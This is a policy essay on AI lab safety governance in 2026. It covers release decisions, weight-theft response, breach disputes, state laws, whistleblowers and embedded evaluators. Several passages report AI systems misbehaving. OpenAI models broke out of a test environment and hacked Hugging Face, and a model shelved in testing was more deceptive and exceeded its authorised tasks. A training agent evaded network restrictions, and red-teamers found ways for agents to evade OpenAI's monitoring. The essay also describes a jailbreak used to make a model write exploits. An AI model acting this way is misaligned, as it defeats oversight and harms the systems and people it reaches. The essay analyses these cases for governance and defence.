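OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a published policy that defines levels of danger for its models and the safeguards each level requires. Writing in Fortune, Nolan (2026) describes two disputes about whether the company followed it. In one, in February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had skipped required safeguards after GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

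In July, two OpenAI models, one unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but noted that the definition covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that those used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not say whether its models had met the definition, but promised a technical report after a review.

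In both disputes, OpenAI and its critics read the same policy in opposite ways. That is a weakness in the rules, because managers under pressure will probably prefer the reading that lets them go ahead. But neither dispute shows that money or rivalry shortened a test, and Nolan doesn't identify any employee whose objection managers overruled.

OpenAI did hold back later in the year. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The news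 came out the day before OpenAI's developer conference, an awkward time to be without a new product. The decision to shelve the model is decent evidence that a safety objection could still stop a launch.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that stopped one launch will stop the next.

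### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, which was expecting to list on the stock market, had described the changes as streamlining. It denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain".

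Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Engadget doesn't explain how it knows this, and its correction followed OpenAI's denial, so the correction adds little independent support for that denial. TNW added the denial to its own story and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

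The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. The disagreement is about whether those people still form a team. To judge, an outsider would need to see:

- staff lists from June and September, with each person's manager and the share of their time that goes to catastrophic risk
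- who compares the risks across all these subjects, and what budget they have
- who signed the decision in early August to slow the next model, after its cyber abilities had reached the critical level
- the record of a disagreement with a product team since July, and how it ended.

OpenAI's denial is accurate if most of the same people still work for one risk manager with a budget. But if the managers of separate groups now decide their pay and priorities, the Financial Times was right in substance.

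There is a reasonable case for spreading the work across engineering teams. TNW points out that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. The drawback is that there may be nobody with an overall view or the authority to stop a launch.

Risk assessment did continue after July. On 3 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But scattered specialists could have made that assessment just as well as a single team. OpenAI has also broken up other safety groups, including a seven-person mission alignment team whose members it reassigned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That history makes the Financial Times account more plausible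 but doesn't prove it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

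Anthropic evidently didn't rush this decision because of its stock-market listing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its filing of 26 October. But Anthropic gave up less than a company that holds back a finished product, because the next model did not exist yet. It had released two other models ten days before the listing.

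Outsiders also can't check whether the pause changed Anthropic's schedule. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might be between training runs and using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches is sceptical but believes Anthropic did reschedule something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An evaluator inside the company could compare the original schedule with the actual start date.

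The delay will probably do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a forecasting group's median estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's separate 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. If Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

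These forecasts don't measure the risk of theft, which was one of the main reasons for the delay. Nobody can steal a model before its training starts, and if Anthropic finishes the security work by then, it can protect every checkpoint from the first day. The benefit of the delay depends on which security measures the company builds in those weeks.

### A release procedure

A company should settle five things while it still has money and a stable board. The procedure is based on the cases above and has not itself been tested.

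1. Fix the release criteria.
2. Appoint someone to sign off releases who doesn't report to the head of product.
3. Open access in stages.
4. Keep a written record of dissent.
5. Decide who signs if that person has left.

The criteria should leave as little as possible to interpretation. Whether a model broke a stated limit in any of 300 test tasks is much harder to dispute than whether it "stays within its authorised scope". If a model breaks no limits in 300 independent tasks, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. The same result in 50 tasks shows only that the rate is probably below 6%. The company can tighten a criterion at any time, but a looser one should take effect only after 90 days and never apply to a model already in testing. Otherwise, managers could loosen a rule as soon as it blocks a release.

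The person who signs off on releases should report to a committee of the board, and their pay shouldn't depend on launch dates. Reporting to the chief executive would be weaker, because the chief executive is usually under the most pressure to bring in money. The board may overrule a refusal to open a hosted service, but it should have to do so in writing and record each director's vote. Publishing weights should require both that person's signature and a board majority, since nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

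Access should begin with staff, then extend to outside testers and defenders, a limited group of customers, and finally the public, all through a hosted service. Each stage needs a minimum length, a condition that ends it and someone on duty who has the power to stop it. The company should practise stopping, because an alert doesn't stop anything by itself. On 20 September a research agent that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Partners should get the model's weights only if they can't do their work through the hosted service, and publishing the weights should come last, if at all.

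Anyone who worked on the tests should be able to add a dated objection to the release file. The person who signs off on the release should answer it before launch, and the board committee should receive a copy that the product team can't edit. If something goes wrong later, the file shows whether the company knew about the problem. A lack of objections proves little at a company that is laying people off, because staff may fear that objecting will get them laid off, so the committee should also speak to a few testers in private.

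Safety chiefs leave often enough that an AI company will probably need a plan for losing the person who signs off on releases. OpenAI's safety lead Lilian Weng left in November 2024, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left in July 2026, and Scandinaro had led preparedness for only about five months before moving to other work. When the signer leaves, a deputy from outside the product team should take over immediately. If the deputy has left too, existing services can continue, but nobody should widen access or release a new model until the board appoints a replacement. Any approval the signer gave for a launch that hasn't happened yet should lapse, because they can no longer withdraw it if new test results come in.

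### What delay costs

Holding a model back also does harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If software maintainers have to wait for a model that could find flaws in their code, they stay exposed for longer, and attackers may get a similar model elsewhere. Staged access reduces this harm by letting defenders in first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it doesn't help the organisations left out, and small ones with weak defences may need the help most.

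A developer that delays a release can also lose its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Foreign rivals may not gain much from such delays. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn so much from released American models, through distillation and in other ways. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have no newer models to learn from in that time, and the gap might hardly change. This assumes that nobody steals the models before release. A longer delay gives thieves more time, so security has to improve before the delay begins.

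If a company is close to insolvency, delaying a release could cause a collapse or forced sale that would put its model weights at risk. The company should calculate how much longer an early launch would keep it in business. Suppose a developer has $10 million, spends $1 million a week and expects a new hosted model to bring in $300,000 a week. Full testing takes six weeks, but the head of sales wants to launch after two.

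| Plan | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|
| Launch to everyone after two weeks | 13.4 weeks |
| Launch to selected customers after two weeks, for half the revenue, and to everyone after six | 12.6 weeks |
| Launch to everyone after six weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Skipping four weeks of tests would keep the company going for only 12 more days. The limited launch would gain six of those days, and is reasonable if the company can finish its tests for the worst harms in the first two weeks. Publishing the weights would bring in no usage fees, and competitors could offer the same model for less than the company charges.

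## Reporting a suspected theft and letting outsiders check

A company that holds a model back for testing has to guard it for longer, and an analyst may notice signs that someone has taken a copy. Turmoil makes the first hours of the response harder, because the people who know the systems may have left. It also gives managers a reason to play the incident down if they are trying to sell the company or calm its investors.

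### The response in order

1. Preserve the logs.
2. Close access.
3. Work out what the thief copied.
4. Tell the authorities and affected partners.
5. Plan for a copy that nobody can recover.

Nobody seems to have tested this order at an AI company, so the reasons for it come from how the measures work. Saving logs and memory comes first because an intruder with an administrator's account can delete logs, and switching a machine off wipes its memory. Security staff should copy the network, cloud, badge and chat logs to storage that no suspect can change, and save the memory of each affected machine. Someone also has to turn off automatic deletion and, if the company is short of cash, make sure the storage bill is paid.

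If a transfer is still running when the team discovers it, the team has time to collect evidence only if outbound traffic is tightly capped. At 1 megabit per second, another hour lets out 450 megabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model compressed tenfold. Over an open 10-gigabit connection, the whole compressed file could leave in 80 seconds, so the team should cut the connection before collecting evidence.

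The company can close a suspected thief's accounts with the same script it uses on the day of a layoff. The script should end every session, revoke every key and stop every AI agent the suspect controls at the same moment, since a thief who loses one account will hurry to use the others. The company should also start its freeze on bulk copying. If the suspect is an executive, the two authorisers who handle disputed authority should approve the closure.

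The team compares the inventory of weights with the logs to work out what was stolen. Suppose 40 gigabytes went to an unknown server. A one-terabyte model would need 25-fold compression to fit. Tenfold seems a reasonable limit for planning, but a company can't rule out a hundredfold, so the team should record the theft of the model as possible. Since 40 gigabytes could also hold about 13 million pages of plain text, the team should assume that every document the account that sent the data could open was stolen.

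The absence of an alarm is poor evidence that nothing happened. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and two of the organisations said they hadn't noticed.

The company's lawyers should then help it contact the police, any regulator with a deadline, the cloud provider, and partners whose data or copies of the model may be at risk. Partners need to hear early because their logs may expire. The first report can be short, as long as it separates what the company knows from what it suspects. One named person and a deputy should have the authority to send it. That person might be the general counsel in a leadership dispute, or the trustee in a liquidation. The trustee will need a list of the reporting deadlines on the first day.

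Last, the company should assume that the thief will run the model without its safeguards. The danger depends on what the model can do that open-weight models can't. If it can find software flaws that they miss, the company should warn the government and the maintainers of important software, and give them access to the model. Keeping it from them achieves little once an attacker has it. The company should also replace every password and key in the stolen code, and search for its watermark in models that appear elsewhere. It shouldn't publish the weights just because they have been stolen, since thousands of people with copies would be much more dangerous than one thief.

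### Cathedral and Anthropic

A company and the person who finds a security flaw in its systems may agree on most of the facts but disagree about how serious the flaw is. In October 2026 the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a months-old security start-up whose founders had worked at the US Department of Government Efficiency, had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws.

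According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Post's report, the researchers first tried for several days to break Anthropic's own software but failed. They then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. The researchers reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models.

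Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not touched weights, code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and told federal officials. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done, which the programme's rules require. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

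Cathedral and Anthropic each had a reason to prefer their own version. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI security to companies and the US government, and that a frightening report is its best advertising. Anthropic had filed to go public hours before the news came out, according to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*.

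Outside opinion was also mixed. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. Several security researchers told the Independent that this was a basic failure in third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack. A senior Trump administration official, quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, worried that if such a young company could do this, China might not be far behind.

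Much of the disagreement arises because Anthropic looked at what the researchers took, which did little harm, while Cathedral looked at what a hostile state could have done by the same route. Anthropic's assurance about weights and code also doesn't cover some algorithmic insights. Slack messages about advanced models are a likely place to find a training method, but nobody has published these messages, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained one.

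Business systems seem to be a common weak point. Infobae reports that in July three researchers from Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours, spending under $3,000 on AI. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

An independent reviewer could settle most of the Cathedral dispute by comparing both sides' logs. The logs would show when the agents first got in, when Anthropic's first alert came, and which files the researchers opened. They might also help with the argument about the rules, since Anthropic tells participants to create accounts with a special email address and to label their traffic. A company and a finder should agree on such a reviewer before either talks to the press.

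### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all deal directly with theft of weights. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, closely follows California's. The EU code binds only the companies that sign it, but other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

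| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | For signatories |
| Security of weights | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | The same | Signatories protect against insiders, including AI models, and describe their security to the EU's AI Office |
| When a company must report a theft of weights | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
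| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for such a breach; 2 to 15 days for serious incidents in general |
| Deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage these risks | No protection | Encourages signatories not to retaliate |

The third row shows a large gap in the state laws. Neither requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt. A company that discovers the theft within days usually can't know what the thief will do with the model, and by the time someone is hurt, it may be hard to connect the injury to the stolen copy. Neither law would have required Anthropic to report the Cathedral intrusion, so the company apparently went beyond them when it told federal officials. The EU Code is stricter because it names the exfiltration of weights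 as an example of a serious breach.

Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they don't cover a very capable model trained with fewer. Only large developers must publish a security plan, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies face fines for failing to report. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Polk. These are small sums for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at more than $900 billion in June.

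A developer can also write an undemanding plan. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and RAISE require a company to follow its plan but set no minimum standard for it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would set a minimum. Delaney and colleagues want the reports on insider risk kept in a confidential annex, because a public version could guide a malicious insider.

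Congress could still override the state laws, but it hadn't done so by the end of November 2026. The main federal attempts so far are a December 2025 executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A Senate draft would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

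The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding new duties on incident reporting, outside audits and risk transparency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors proposed on 19 November to let stricter state laws stand, but she hasn't released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats will control both houses from January.

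There are reasonable arguments for and against federal preemption of state AI rules. At a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group argued that differing state rules are hardest on small companies, while a Utah legislator objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For now, a developer should prepare to meet New York's 72-hour deadline from 1 January.

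### Whether layoffs, a sale or insolvency trigger a duty

Neither state law mentions layoffs or insolvency. New York comes closest by requiring large developers to file a statement that names their owners. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. The state can learn from the statement who owns the model, but not whether anyone is still guarding it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

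Layoffs can indirectly trigger a legal duty. For example, if a large developer's published plan promises round-the-clock monitoring of its unreleased weights and the company then lays off the people who do it, it has to replace them or publish a weaker plan, with its reasons, within 30 days. If it does neither, it has broken its own plan and California can fine it. This may be the most useful legal check on security cuts at present, but it works only if the original plan was specific.

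Both laws could stop applying to a model after it is sold. They cover companies that have trained a frontier model, and Davis Wright Tremaine says they don't cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models. So a firm that buys weights at a bankruptcy auction and only runs them might have no duty to report their theft. A developer in trouble is also likely to be too small for the stricter rules. In December 2025, Character.AI was earning money at a rate of about $34 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold. The seller should therefore ask the court to write security and reporting duties into the sale order.

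### Telling a theft from a safety disclosure

An employee who sends internal material outside the company may be stealing it or warning someone about a danger. A company in turmoil has trouble telling the difference, because an employee who criticizes the leadership can look disloyal. Two disputes at OpenAI show how hard this is.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises the account he gave on a podcast. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its weights and algorithmic secrets against espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he sent it to the board, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned.

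OpenAI's main stated reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner had shared a planning document with outside researchers six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the only confidential material OpenAI could point to was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which his team had already said in public. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming in its investigation. In the New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (July 2024), OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure and disagreed with his description of its security.

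On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

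Four questions help to sort out such cases: what the person shared, with whom, through what channel, and who decides whether it was wrong.

| | Aschenbrenner | Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
|---|---|---|
| What | A security memo, and a planning document with the secrets removed, by his account | Information that OpenAI calls sensitive, with no public details |
| With whom | The board got the memo, and outside researchers got the document | METR, at least in Korbak's case |
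| Channel | Directly to directors, and by shared document | In dispute |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Sending the memo to the board should never have been an offence. Directors are responsible for the company's security and can't do that job if staff need permission to tell them about a weakness. The planning document is less clear-cut. It depends mainly on whether the date in it was already public, which anyone with the document could check. In the 2026 case, a reviewer would need to see the messages to METR and the agreement on what METR was allowed to know. If the agreement covered the information, a complaint about how the researchers shared it seems a weak reason to dismiss someone. If they sent secrets that it didn't cover, OpenAI has better grounds. Neither case looks like theft, because nothing public suggests that any of the four took model weights or tried to sell anything.

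The same questions can expose a thief who claims to be a whistleblower. Someone who wants to warn a regulator that the access logs are broken needs a few examples, not the training code. If an employee copied the whole code repository to a personal account a week before joining a rival, their claim to be a whistleblower is hard to believe.

In both disputes, the company decided whether employees who had criticised it had broken its rules. It would be better for an outside lawyer who reports to independent directors to decide. The lawyer could have two weeks, for example, during which the employee would stay on full pay but have no access to secrets. If a fight for control has split the board, both sides should have to approve the choice of lawyer.

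SB 53 now gives some of these employees legal protection. They can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, update the person who complained each month on the investigation, and report to directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the complaint.

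SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices unguarded weights has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of protected recipients also omits outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a danger seems to have less protection under SB 53 than one who tells the attorney general, even if METR's staff work in the same building as the employee.

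In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees proposed an anonymous route for reporting concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They accepted that staff should try this route before going public, but thought staff should stay free to tell the public where no such route existed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that disclosing a lab's confidential information can itself be dangerous, and that the proposal would let safety staff release secrets on their own judgment. This is a strong objection to publishing a training method, but a much weaker one to telling a regulator that nobody is monitoring the model weights.

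### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor who already works in the building could notice missing guards without waiting for a whistleblower. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

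| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Each assessor |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | None announced | OpenAI can ask for one |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR is also in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who has legal powers and works for the government. METR is a non-profit that stays because Anthropic allows it to, and new owners or a new chief executive might end the arrangement when outsiders most need it.

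Neither company seems to have said publicly that these assessors will check how well it protects its weights against people. Their known work is mostly about how AI models behave, but this overlaps with security because an AI agent with access to weights is a kind of insider. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the tests began. The tests led OpenAI to start monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

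The assessors would need little more than permission to extend their work to human insiders. They could see the control register, the exceptions that executives have asked for, and the weekly count of people who can read the weights. They shouldn't be able to read the weights, because by the earlier formula, adding six readers to a list of 30 would raise the insider risk by about a fifth. The contract should keep the assessors in place for at least six months after a change of control, and let them tell a regulator if the company locks them out or cuts its security staff. It should also name a deputy contact, because Twitter's assessor kept losing its main contact.

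### What the published frameworks promise

Assessors and regulators need specific promises to check a company against, and most published promises are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so most could improve considerably by adopting each other's commitments.

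The weakest areas include the ones that matter most in a crisis. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Many companies say they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who decides or who can refuse. Under SB 53 a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but a violation is hard to show when the company only said it may consider a step.

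The grades measure what companies have written down, and companies may do more or less in practice. They also record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Several frameworks have probably changed since December 2025. A low grade is therefore decent evidence that outsiders can't hold a company to much, but weak evidence that the company protects its weights badly.

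### When the government steps in

A government can also act directly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave the company about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

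A way around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make the model find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Washington may have had wider worries, as Insurance Journal reported at the time that officials were increasingly concerned about stolen weights and insider threats at AI companies. But the order restricted access to models running on Anthropic's own servers, so it would have done nothing about a copy someone had already taken.

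The department withdrew the order almost 20 days later, after Anthropic made several commitments. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and agreed to give the government access to new models before release and to report malicious activity. The public may be somewhat safer as a result, though the two sides might have achieved the same by talking privately. Meanwhile, every customer lost access to both models without notice. Five senators later warned that such unpredictable action could push customers towards Chinese open-weight models.

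An order like this could also weaken the protection of weights. If two of a company's eight approvers and its only expert on the monitoring system are foreign nationals, the company could lose all three in 90 minutes. The control register should therefore show whether each measure could continue if an order shut out some staff, and the company should get legal advice on how to record this. The company also needs a tested way to switch off one model without switching off the logs.

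The letter that lifted the controls lets the department restore them "should circumstances change", but doesn't define what counts as a change. A sale of the company or a fight over who runs it might well qualify, so a buyer should ask the department before the deal closes.
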